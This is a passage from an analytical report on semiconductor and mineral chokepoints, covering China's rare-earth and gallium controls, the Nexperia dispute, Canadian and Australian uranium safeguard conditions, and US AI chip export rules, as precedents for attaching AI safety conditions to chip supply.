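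The factories in China are a more serious weakness. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, while SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and these plants need American equipment. In 2023 the US government gave the two companies open-ended permission to import it, but withdrew that permission at the end of 2025. SK Hynix now needs annual licences that limit quantities, according to Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. The licences do not allow it to expand capacity or upgrade its technology. In early November 2026 it was still negotiating its permits for 2027. Washington could slow these factories by issuing the next licence late, much as Japan did with hydrogen fluoride.

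SK Hynix wanted to equip an empty cleanroom in Dalian, China, and use the profits to help pay for two NAND factories in New York, which would have cost about $45 billion. The Trump administration had been asking for this kind of investment, but American officials held up the equipment for Dalian despite the offer. By early December, SK Hynix's subsidiary Solidigm had scrapped the New York plans. Money was probably part of the reason, since SK Hynix had shelved Solidigm's stock market listing in October.

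Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington is imposing heavy costs on companies whose cooperation it needs. The US government has nonetheless increased the pressure with a trade finding that proposed a 15 percent tariff on Korean goods, which could rise to 25 percent, and cited South Korea's state-backed chip expansion as a cause of excess capacity. Chips made up 24.4 percent of South Korean exports in 2025, according to AMRO (2026), a regional economic research organisation, so a prolonged dispute over them would hurt the whole economy.

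President Lee Jae Myung replied publicly that the world had too few chips, not too many, according to Faisal (2026), in *South Korea Pushes Back as US Threatens 25% Tariffs Over Chip Buildout*. He did not add that American data centres would be short of memory without South Korea, though officials may have said so in private. In September his government had confirmed that chip investment was part of its talks with Washington, according to Stan (2026), in *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*. Japan has been cautious too. During the 2025 tariff talks, its finance minister named Japan's holdings of US government bonds as a possible bargaining tool, but said two days later that Japan was not considering selling them.

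## China's mineral export controls and the Nexperia dispute

China has used its exports as leverage against the United States several times since 2023, whereas Japan and South Korea have avoided threatening Washington with theirs. China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, which chipmakers and their suppliers need in small amounts. These minerals are its main leverage against American chip controls, and it has also put pressure on the Netherlands and Japan. A chokepoint holder that wanted to attach safety conditions to chips or machines for Chinese buyers would have to expect similar pressure.

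### What chipmakers need from China

AI processors consist mostly of silicon and contain almost no gallium. Gallium is more important in the equipment around them, because its compounds handle high frequencies and voltages better than silicon. Manufacturers use these compounds in radar, radio links, the lasers that send data through optical fibre and some newer power supplies for data centres. Germanium matters more for making the processor itself. To make transistors for a 2-nanometre chip, a foundry deposits alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then etches away the silicon-germanium to leave thin sheets of silicon that carry the current.

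Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that are hard to separate from one another. The motors that position the wafer in a lithography machine use neodymium magnets, and manufacturers often add dysprosium or terbium so the magnets keep their strength when hot. Toolmakers line etching chambers with yttrium oxide because it resists the corrosive gas inside, and chipmakers polish wafers with cerium oxide.

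China's control is much stronger in refining than in mining. According to the International Energy Agency, China mined 60 percent of the rare earths used in magnets in 2024, refined 91 percent and made 94 percent of the finished magnets, up from about half in 2005. Producers recover gallium while refining bauxite for aluminium, so it has no mines of its own. The US Geological Survey's *Gallium* (2025) puts China's share of primary production at 99 percent. Kazakhstan, Hungary and Germany stopped producing it between 2013 and 2016. China's share of refined germanium, a by-product of zinc and coal, is lower, at roughly 60 percent.

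USGS's *Gallium* (2026) estimates that American companies consumed 19 tonnes of gallium in 2025, when imported metal cost an average of $580 a kilogram. At that price, the country's annual supply would cost only about $11 million. Most buyers could afford to pay several times as much, so China's leverage comes from the possibility that they cannot buy any at all.

### Controls from 2010 to early 2025

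China's reputation for using mineral exports as leverage dates from September 2010, when a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coastguard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. Traders soon reported that Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan had stopped, and Japan released the captain within days of the first reports. China denied imposing an embargo, and economists who later examined the trade data doubted that shipments had fallen as sharply as the reports implied. In July, before the collision, China had also cut its worldwide export quota for the year by about 40 percent. That cut probably did more than any embargo to push up prices, which rose roughly tenfold for some rare earths by mid-2011.

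China's next controls were a response to chip policy. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its licence rule for immersion machines, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from August. China exported about 5 tonnes of gallium metal and 8 tonnes of germanium in July, and none of either in August. Shipments resumed as officials began to issue licences, and the average price of US gallium imports was lower in 2023 than in 2022. The Dutch rule took effect in September as planned.

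On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking tools and HBM, China stopped sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to American buyers. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), China would refuse such exports "in principle" and check graphite exports more strictly. China also warned companies in other countries not to pass Chinese material on to the United States.

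American gallium imports rose despite the ban, from 11 tonnes in 2024 to an estimated 25 tonnes in 2025, according to USGS, although the average price rose by about a third. China had directly supplied only 18 percent of American gallium imports between 2021 and 2024, less than either Canada or Japan. Some Chinese gallium probably continued to reach the United States through other countries. Imports also exceeded American consumption for the first time in years, which suggests that someone was stockpiling gallium.

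In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, terbium and yttrium, and for magnets containing them. The requirement applied to every destination, so buyers could not avoid it by buying through another country. China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Some car factories cut production or closed temporarily (Electric Energy Online, 2026). They included a Ford plant in Chicago and a Suzuki line in Japan.

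In late May the United States told the three main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China. The two governments reached an understanding in London in June. Chinese magnet exports to the United States rose from 46 tonnes in May to 353 in June, and the United States lifted the software restriction in early July. This is the clearest case in which minerals helped China reverse a chip control. But the control had lasted only about six weeks, and American officials may have imposed it partly to have something to trade.

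### The 0.1 percent rule

At the end of September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms. This Affiliates Rule would have brought thousands of Chinese subsidiaries under US restrictions. China replied on 9 October with its widest mineral controls so far. These added five more rare earths and some refining equipment, battery materials and industrial diamonds. They also applied to some goods made and sold outside China. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long used this form of control for chips.

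The Chinese rule resembled the American de minimis rule, with a far lower threshold. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of their value. The goods listed were chiefly magnets and sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin metal films. Many news reports mistakenly took the threshold to cover any product. A German company selling €10,000 of magnets to an American customer would need permission from Beijing if the magnets contained at least €10 worth of Chinese dysprosium. Under the usual American threshold of 25 percent, the controlled content would have to exceed €2,500.

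China also copied the idea behind the foreign direct product rule (FDPR). Listed goods would need a licence if their maker had used Chinese technology for mining, refining or magnet-making, even if the raw material came from elsewhere. Officials would normally refuse licences for foreign military users and for companies on China's blacklists. The same would apply to those companies' majority-owned subsidiaries, an approach similar to the Affiliates Rule.

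Under a separate procedure, Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to allow rare earth exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials used to produce either. The same procedure covered exports for AI research with possible military uses. This was milder than a ban, but it would have let China approve supplies for one foundry and delay them for another. The applications would also have shown officials which companies used Chinese rare earths and for what, which resembles the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described.

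The IEA estimated that the October rules could put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, according to the energy site Enlit. That figure is the value of the industries that depend on the minerals, so actual losses would probably have been much smaller.

### The truce and its extension

Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods, then met Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October 2025. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule. China had planned to start applying the 0.1 percent threshold on 1 December, so no company had to comply with it.

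The suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026. On 9 November, China extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the American rule to the same date. *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* (Ma, 2026) lists other measures that China kept on hold, including port fees and export controls on 16 American organisations.

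China dealt separately with the 2024 ban on mineral sales to the United States, extending its suspension on 24 November. The controls that matter most for chips then stood as follows:

| Announced | Control | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | In force |
| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
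| December 2024 | Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | In force |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| October 2025 | Licences for five more rare earths, and the 0.1 percent rule | On hold until 10 January 2027 |

The truce therefore left China able to slow shipments at any time. Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, said the latest step paused restrictions specific to the United States but left the general licensing system in place, according to Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The day after China announced the step, Washington proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.

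### Pressure on Japan

The truce did not protect American allies. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a situation in which Japanese law might allow its armed forces to fight. China demanded a retraction. On 6 January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to Japan's military and to anyone else whose use of them would strengthen it. The next day it opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas that chipmakers use to deposit silicon films. In February it barred 20 Japanese organisations from receiving dual-use goods and put 20 more on a watch list.

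A Japanese chip supplier with no military customers could formally still buy Chinese rare earths, but the phrase about strengthening Japan's military is vague enough for an official to delay almost any shipment while asking how the goods will be used. Japan had used a similar method against South Korea in 2019. Takaichi refused to withdraw her remark, and her party won a large majority in the February election. Any Japanese leader would have found it hard to give in publicly to pressure over Taiwan, so China could probably get more from Tokyo on a less sensitive matter than this case suggests.

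### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

China's dispute with the Netherlands concerned simple chips. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and other components that often cost a few cents each. Carmakers use hundreds of them in a single vehicle. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia for more than 30 billion yuan between 2018 and 2020, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on the Entity List, and the Affiliates Rule would have extended the restrictions to Nexperia.

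On 30 September 2025, the day after BIS issued that rule, the Dutch economy minister took powers over Nexperia under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before. He could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe, while normal production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). The government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving assets, money and technology to a foreign entity.

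The Dutch government denied acting for Washington, but court papers show that American officials had told it in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace Zhang to qualify for an exemption from US restrictions. The government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) also says it had been trying to secure an exemption from the Affiliates Rule. American pressure was probably one reason for the timing, even if Dutch worries about the company were genuine.

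In a separate case, European managers asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to intervene. The court suspended Zhang on 1 October and gave the voting rights of Wingtech's shares to a Dutch lawyer, as Just Auto reports.

### China's export block and the car plants

On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Europe but had sent about 70 percent of its chips to China for packaging, so European carmakers could not get finished parts even though the wafer factories in Germany and Britain were still running. In late October the Dutch headquarters then stopped sending wafers to the Chinese packaging plant in Dongguan, saying the plant's local managers would not meet their payment obligations.

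Honda began cutting output at its American and Canadian plants on 27 October. The next day, 24 days after China's ban, it stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico, according to Jiji Press' *Honda Halts Production at Mexico Plant amid Chip Shortage* (2025). The plant can make about 200,000 vehicles a year.

China agreed to let exports resume as part of the deal between Trump and Xi, and dropped its restrictions at the start of November. On 19 November the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, suspended his order in return, calling China's measures "a show of goodwill". Honda planned to resume normal production at its North American plants on 24 November, according to the car site MotorBiscuit.

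The shortage lasted longer than the export ban. Honda closed three plants in China at the end of December, and Reuters' *Honda extends China plants suspension on chip shortage* (2026) reports that they stayed shut until 19 January, though Honda did not directly blame Nexperia for the closure. Honda estimated that chip shortages would reduce its operating profit by about 150 billion yen in the year to March 2026 and its North American sales by 110,000 units, according to SemiMedia. Carmakers had found ways around the problem by March, according to *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) by the law firm CMS.

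### The court rulings and the position now

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into how Zhang had run the company. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says there were signs that he had mishandled a conflict of interest and had changed the company's strategy under the threat of US sanctions without consulting colleagues. Sterling and Meijer of Reuters report that the conflict concerned a Shanghai plant that he owned and that did business with Nexperia. Wingtech's lawyers argued that he was sensibly turning the company toward China, the world's largest car market. The court kept him suspended and left the shares under the lawyer's control. It said the minister's order had played no part in its decision.

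In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia in a court in Dongguan, China, seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. In August the court froze 2.14 billion yuan of assets belonging to Nexperia and a sister company, along with their stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia filed its own claim in the Netherlands for about $2 billion against Wingtech, Zhang and its former Chinese arm, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026).

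On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its Chinese claims and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business. Most of the obligations carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The ruling also lets the court-appointed officials look for new investors. Wingtech says they proposed a "Two Circles" plan, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outsiders would take control of the rest. It rejected the plan as expropriation. The officials deny preparing to divide the company or sell a majority stake.

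In practice Nexperia has already split. Wingtech controls the Chinese subsidiaries, while the Dutch side is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that Wingtech plans to appeal and says the November ruling has no effect in China. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, presumably in large part because it could no longer count most of Nexperia's sales as its own.

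China's export ban quickly persuaded a Dutch minister to suspend his order, but more than a year later Wingtech had still not regained control of Nexperia. A Dutch court had taken that control away, and the minister could not tell the court what to decide. A foreign government trying to enforce AI safety conditions could face the same difficulty in the United States, where a judge or Congress might block terms that a president had agreed to.

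### What China gained, and how fast

China got the Affiliates Rule suspended six weeks after BIS issued it, and helped end the restriction on chip design software about as quickly. Both measures were new, and Washington could drop them without admitting that its older policy had failed. Rare earths were probably a major reason for the suspension, but not the only one, because the truce also covered tariffs, port fees and American farm exports.

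China had much less success against existing chip controls. The Netherlands and the United States kept theirs and tightened some of them, and Washington tightened its controls again in November 2026, during the truce. China may have deterred other restrictions, but there is little public evidence of which ones because officials rarely announce measures they decide not to take.

Mineral controls, like a cutoff of photoresist, work faster than controls on chipmaking machines. In 2025, two Chinese controls stopped car plants within weeks, whereas Chinese foundries kept working with the lithography machines they already owned. This speed gives China an advantage in the first months of a dispute, but it also encourages buyers to prepare for the next one. Many can do so more cheaply than China can build its own EUV machine.

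### Stockpiles and new refineries

At the end of 2025, American gallium users held 3.4 tonnes in stock, enough for about nine weeks of normal use. A two-year reserve would be 38 tonnes and cost about $22 million at 2025 prices, although buying that much at once would raise the price. In February 2026 the Trump administration announced Project Vault, a $12 billion stockpile of critical minerals for American manufacturers. Stocks of finished chips and magnets are harder to plan, because companies need hundreds of different types and designs change.

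New gallium production is fairly easy to start because a company can add the equipment to an existing alumina refinery. Alcoa's project in Western Australia, which the American, Australian and Japanese governments support, is meant to produce about 100 tonnes a year, roughly five times what the United States consumes.

Rare earths take longer to replace. After 2010 Japan financed Lynas, an Australian mining company, and reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to about 60 percent over more than a decade. Dysprosium and terbium have been the hardest to replace, and Lynas produced its first separated dysprosium only in 2025. The IEA found that refining became more concentrated in 2025 for most minerals, but not for rare earths. *China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, reports that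 the growth outside China is still small and that global investment in critical minerals fell by 9 percent.

In 2026 European buyers were paying about five times the Chinese price for gallium, dysprosium and terbium, and almost three times for germanium. A new refinery can do well at those prices, but China could bankrupt it by relaxing its controls and letting the price fall. The US government tried to remove this risk in 2025 by guaranteeing the American miner MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. If new producers get that kind of support, China's leverage from gallium could weaken considerably within a few years, but its leverage from heavy rare earths such as dysprosium will probably last into the 2030s.

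### When this would affect AI safety conditions

China would have a strong reason to retaliate if conditions applied to its own developers. If the Dutch government made the servicing of ASML's machines in China depend on Chinese AI companies accepting outside inspections, China could delay the magnets that ASML's suppliers need, or stop exports of a cheap component as it did with Nexperia. ASML said in October 2025 that its existing stocks would let it cope with the new rare-earth rules in the short term. Building a larger reserve before announcing any condition would give Dutch ministers more time to negotiate, but it would not protect Dutch carmakers and electronics companies, which China could target instead.

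China would have little reason to object to a condition that applied only to American developers. It might even welcome one, and it could offer the chokepoint holder reliable mineral supplies to help it withstand American pressure. But accepting that offer would strengthen the argument in Washington that the condition was designed to help China. American officials would probably agree to limits on their own companies only if Chinese developers faced similar ones, and a condition covering both countries' developers would expose the chokepoint holder to retaliation from Beijing as well.

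## How Canada and Australia attached non-proliferation conditions to uranium

In the 1970s Canada and Australia asked their uranium customers to promise not to use the uranium for nuclear weapons, and to accept inspections for as long as the material existed. These terms were closer to an AI safety condition than China's demands have been, since China has mostly withheld minerals to make other governments drop trade restrictions. Canada stopped shipments to Japan and its European allies for roughly a year until they agreed to new terms. Canada's suspension is the closest precedent for a chip supplier imposing safety conditions on friendly countries, although Canada had several advantages that a chip supplier would lack.

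### Canada's terms before and after India's test

Natural uranium must be processed before it can be used in a bomb. One way is to enrich it, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235. Another is to use it in a reactor, which turns some of the uranium into plutonium that a reprocessing plant can then separate from the spent fuel. Both methods also have civilian uses, so a supplier cannot tell from the equipment alone what a customer intends.

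In 1965 Canada decided to export uranium and other nuclear materials only for peaceful purposes, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission. Canada refused to sell France uranium for weapons, but France went ahead with its nuclear tests. In July 1966 Judy LaMarsh, a Canadian minister, said she thought the French had got their uranium "from Africa or somewhere" (New Zealand Press Association, *Refusal by Canada*).

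Canada's policy relied largely on customers keeping their word. On 18 May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised in writing to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it described the explosion as peaceful too (Leaver, 2009, *Nuclear Safeguards*). No outside inspectors had been checking, partly because the two countries had agreed the sale before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) existed (Stewart, 2025, *Finally a functional regime*).

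In December 1974 Canada announced stricter terms. Global Affairs Canada's *Notice to Exporters* (1994) summarises them, and a 1977 report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, adds some details. Customers had to sign an agreement with these provisions:

- No explosive use. This covered all nuclear explosions, so a customer could no longer claim an exception for a peaceful one.
- Safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting to detect diversion. They covered Canadian equipment and material for life, as well as any plutonium or other fissile material made with them.
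- Fallback safeguards, which would take over if the IAEA or its European counterpart could no longer inspect.
- Canadian consent before the customer reprocessed the material, enriched it to a high level or transferred it to another country.
- Adequate physical protection against theft.

Under these terms, a country could still burn Canadian uranium in inspected power stations and make a bomb from uranium it had mined or bought elsewhere. On 22 December 1976 Canada's external affairs minister, Don Jamieson, closed this gap for future contracts with countries that did not have nuclear weapons. These countries would have to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or otherwise accept international safeguards on their entire nuclear programme, known as full-scope safeguards. Canada would end nuclear shipments to any that exploded a nuclear device.

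In his statement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Canada Regarding Its New Nuclear Export Policy* (1977), Jamieson regretted that the main suppliers had not agreed on a common rule, and said Canada would accept "the commercial consequences of being clearly ahead of other suppliers". He also referred to the demands of Canadian public opinion. Khazaeli (2018), in *Atomic Middle Power*, argues that Canada's nuclear exports depended less on military strategy than on Canadians' beliefs about their country's role in the world. That fits this episode well, since the Indian test had embarrassed Canada without threatening it.

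### The halt in shipments

Canada also wanted existing customers to accept the 1974 terms. After two years of talks, Japan and the European Community still refused to give Canada a veto over reprocessing and high enrichment, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, a campaign group. Canada stopped shipping uranium to both in December 1976 or January 1977 (accounts differ).

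By February 1977 West Germany was reportedly in difficulties, and European officials thought they had found a way round French objections, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Canada, Common Market near nuclear accord*. A settlement still took most of another year. One obstacle was "double labelling", in which Canada and the United States could both claim rights over the same fuel because much Canadian uranium passed through American enrichment plants on its way to Japan and Europe. On 15 November 1977 the two countries exchanged notes that gave Canada a say over uranium it sold to the United States for resale elsewhere. NZPA-Reuter reported at the time that this allowed shipments to resume but did not settle every problem of double labelling.

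Canada and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, reached a settlement on 16 January 1978. EUR-Lex's *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978) contains the letters they exchanged. Euratom promised not to use Canadian material for nuclear weapons, other nuclear explosives or any other military purpose. It also accepted inspections, and a replacement system if those inspections lapsed. These terms would apply for as long as any of the material existed, and an arbitration panel could resolve disputes.

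Canada gave way on the veto, at least for the time being. Under the main text, Euratom could reprocess Canadian material or enrich it beyond 20 percent only on conditions agreed in writing, but an annex made those conditions lenient. Euratom had to tell Canada in advance the quantities, the plant and the intended use, and the two sides would consult. Euratom could then go ahead in any plant that was operating or planned. The annex was meant to last until negotiators could use the results of an international study of the fuel cycle, which they expected to take about two years.

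The same annex broadly limited Canadian supplies to Euratom's current needs. This made it harder for Europe to stockpile uranium before the next round of talks, so Canada kept some leverage for negotiating the permanent terms.

Canada gave special treatment to Britain and France, the two European nuclear powers. It allowed Britain to go up to 18 months from December 1976 without IAEA checks on Canadian material. France could not use Canadian uranium in its own reactors until it had an inspection agreement, but French plants could enrich or reprocess it for other countries.

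Japan accepted stricter wording in its August 1978 protocol with Canada, which required written consent before either country reprocessed the other's material, enriched it beyond 20 percent, stored the resulting plutonium or sent it abroad.

### Australia's version

Australia adopted a similar policy before it signed new export contracts, so it could impose the policy without interrupting supplies. A public inquiry under Justice Russell Fox had warned that the nuclear industry was unintentionally raising the risk of nuclear war. The Parliament of Australia's *International Safeguards and Related Matters* quotes the inquiry's advice to sell uranium only to parties to the NPT and to persuade other suppliers to do the same.

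Prime Minister Malcolm Fraser announced Australia's uranium safeguards policy on 24 May 1977. Leaver calls the system of bilateral agreements essentially a Canadian invention, and the Parliament of Australia's *Safeguards Policy* supports this. Australia required IAEA safeguards from the moment the uranium left Australian ownership, with fallback arrangements. Buyers also needed Australia's consent to retransfer the uranium, reprocess it or enrich it beyond 20 percent. Fraser's government chose 20 percent because it was too low for a practical weapon but high enough for most peaceful uses.

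To buy Australian uranium, countries without nuclear weapons had to belong to the NPT. Nuclear powers only had to promise not to use Australian material for military or explosive purposes, so they could keep making weapons with other uranium. Canada's full-scope condition also exempted nuclear powers.

Australia later defined "military" broadly to include naval reactors, depleted uranium munitions and the production of tritium for weapons, according to the foreign ministry's *Australia's Uranium Export Policies*. Inspectors cannot follow individual atoms once a plant has mixed uranium from several countries, so officials track quantities on paper as the material moves through the fuel cycle.

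### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

Canada and Australia could not stop a buyer from going to a less demanding seller. The main attempt to solve this problem was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States initiated and which began meeting in London in 1975. Its seven founders were Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, the United States and West Germany.

Canada, Britain and the United States wanted full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. Stewart's archival research shows that in September 1975 British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour, and thought two more would agree if France did. France, which had not signed the NPT and considered it discriminatory, refused. Britain suggested a compromise in which any facility that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards, but American officials doubted it would work.

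The guidelines the group published in 1978 therefore left out Canada's main condition. They did include promises not to use exports for nuclear explosions, safeguards on the exported items, physical protection and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. According to NonproArchive's *Pages 27-30 from FCO 66912* (2023), Canada had also proposed in April 1977 that the guidelines be made binding, partly by changing "should" to "shall". They remained voluntary.

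The group then stopped meeting until 1991. Stewart argues that this slowed export controls. Britain had known since 1976 that Pakistan was buying useful equipment that no supplier controlled, but arranging controls with other suppliers one item at a time took years. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War brought the group back together. France joined the NPT in 1992, and the suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards the same year, more than 15 years after Jamieson's speech.

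The group now has 48 members. Its guidelines are still not legally binding, and it decides by consensus, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Each government applies them through its own export laws. But a common rule makes suppliers less tempted to win contracts by offering weaker terms, as a Canadian official told the House of Commons.

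### Why the buyers accepted

Canada stopped its shipments when uranium sellers were in a strong position. After the oil crisis of 1973–74, Western Europe and Japan were counting on nuclear power to reduce their oil imports. Uranium was scarce, and its market price had reached about $40 a pound in 1976, while some buyers held older contracts at $8 to $9.50, according to *Uranium Industry 1976 and Its Problems*. A few years later, the United States, Canada, South Africa and France had 77 percent of production capacity outside the communist bloc, according to Multinational Monitor (1981). Canada could also expect to sell the delayed uranium later, so the halt probably cost it less than the value of a year's exports.

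American policy made it less useful for buyers to turn to other suppliers. President Carter, who took office in January 1977, opposed reprocessing and wanted stricter controls of his own. Euratom bought about half its reactor fuel, and all its highly enriched uranium for research, from the United States. In March 1978 Carter signed a law that threatened to stop those supplies unless Euratom agreed to renegotiate its terms. The Press (1978) reported that eight of the nine member states were ready to talk but France objected. This threat came after Canada's settlement, but American pressure for similar terms was already clear in 1977. Earlier, the United States had stayed out of Canada's dispute with France over full-scope safeguards because it did not want to isolate the French, according to the Wilson Center.

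The buyers had also already accepted inspections by the IAEA. The agreement covering Euratom's seven members without nuclear weapons came into force on 21 February 1977, during the halt. These countries had agreed to the inspections under the NPT, so Canada did not need to persuade them to admit Canadian inspectors.

Perhaps most importantly, the countries under pressure had already renounced nuclear weapons, so West Germany and Japan gave up very little by promising not to make bombs from Canadian uranium. But a veto over reprocessing could have interfered with their energy plans, and Canada had to compromise with Euratom on this point.

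### Weaker terms and the exception for India

Australia's consent rights weakened too. In November 1980 its government offered to approve reprocessing in advance for producing energy and managing spent fuel, instead of deciding each request separately. It later gave this general consent to Euratom, France, Japan, Sweden and Switzerland. The change gave power companies more certainty, but Australia could no longer refuse individual shipments on their merits.

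Canada made a larger concession to China over two CANDU power reactors at Qinshan. These reactors are hard to monitor because operators can refuel them without shutting them down, so inspectors would need to visit about every nine days. As a recognised nuclear power, China did not have to accept inspections under the NPT, and the IAEA did not want to pay for them. Leaver reports that in 2002 China put the reactors on its list of sites open to inspection, on the understanding that the IAEA would not inspect them. Canada again had to rely on a promise, although the reactors were nominally under safeguards.

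India kept its nuclear weapons through decades of being cut off from most nuclear trade, and it tested more of them in May 1998. In 2008, after the United States had sought civilian nuclear cooperation with India, the Nuclear Suppliers Group let its members sell to the country. India had to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones and accept IAEA safeguards on the civilian ones, but it did not have to join the NPT. In effect, the suppliers returned to something like Canada's 1974 terms. Inspectors can check what happens to imported uranium, but imports may free India's own uranium for weapons.

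Canada concluded its own agreement with India in 2012. Khazaeli notes that critics said it rewarded a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty. In March 2026 the Canadian company Cameco signed a contract worth about C$2.6 billion to supply uranium from 2027 to 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026). *Australia agrees to sell uranium to India, ending a long stalemate* (Graham-McLay, 2026) reports that concern about weapons held up Australia's exports after a 2014 agreement. The two governments signed the final arrangements only in July 2026.

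The earlier conditions still have value despite the India exception, because they apply to most other customers. But the exception suggests that suppliers find it hard to keep a condition on sales to a large market once their most powerful ally wants it waived.

### How chips differ from uranium

A reactor uses up its fuel, so its owner has to keep buying more, but AI chips keep working for years. If a developer planned to double its computing power in a year and a supplier cut it off at the start, the developer would end the year with half of what it had planned. It could still run its existing models and train new ones on the chips it had. A chip supplier therefore has more leverage over a company's expansion than over what it already does. To enforce lasting obligations like those in the Euratom agreement, the supplier would need to withhold something the developer still wanted, such as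 new chips or software support.

Inspectors can weigh uranium, measure its enrichment and visit the few plants that can make weapons material. They could count chips too, but a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work without any outward sign, much as a CANDU reactor can change its fuel. Technology for checking what chips compute is still developing. Chip conditions could also share a weakness of Canada's 1974 terms. If they covered only new Taiwanese chips, a developer could use those for permitted work and do forbidden work on older or American-made ones. To prevent this, a supplier would need something like full-scope safeguards, covering all of a company's computing, which developers would probably resist much more strongly.

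Chip suppliers face less competition than uranium exporters did. France could get uranium from Africa in the 1960s, and even in the tight market of 1977 no exporter had anything close to TSMC's share of advanced chips or ASML's monopoly on EUV machines. Australia has the world's largest known uranium resources but is only the fourth-largest producer, so it would struggle to cause a uranium shortage by itself, whereas either Taiwan or the Netherlands could cause a shortage of advanced chips.

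The uranium suppliers had far more support from Washington than a chipmaking supplier would have. Canada was pressing countries that also depended on American nuclear fuel, for a goal that the United States shared. An AI safety condition on American companies would put the supplier in conflict with Washington. The uranium conditions offer little guidance on that problem, because Canada required the United States to keep Canadian uranium out of its nuclear weapons but did not ask it to stop making them.

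Governments also broadly agreed on what counted as misuse. By the mid-1970s, most had accepted a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons (the NPT). India exploited the main ambiguity by calling its nuclear explosion peaceful, but Canada could remove that ambiguity by prohibiting all nuclear explosives. AI has no equally clear line between acceptable use and misuse. A limit on training compute would be as easy to write down as the 20 percent limit on enrichment, but it would be a weaker sign of danger, because a large model may be harmless and a smaller one may help someone carry out a cyberattack. Proposals for a chip version of the NPT would have to specify which uses to prohibit before a supplier could fairly punish anyone for them.

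## Conditions the United States has attached to AI chip exports

Like the Canadian and Australian terms for uranium, American conditions on AI chips include approved buyers, inspections and obligations that continue after delivery. But Canada and Australia prohibited a particular use, while the United States has mostly regulated who may own the chips and where they must stay, and more recently what the buyer or seller must pay. Large-scale smuggling has tested the American conditions and provides evidence about compliance.

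### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then made exceptions that depended on where the buyer was and where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) describes three tiers:

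- Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 allies, including the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. They kept almost unrestricted access.
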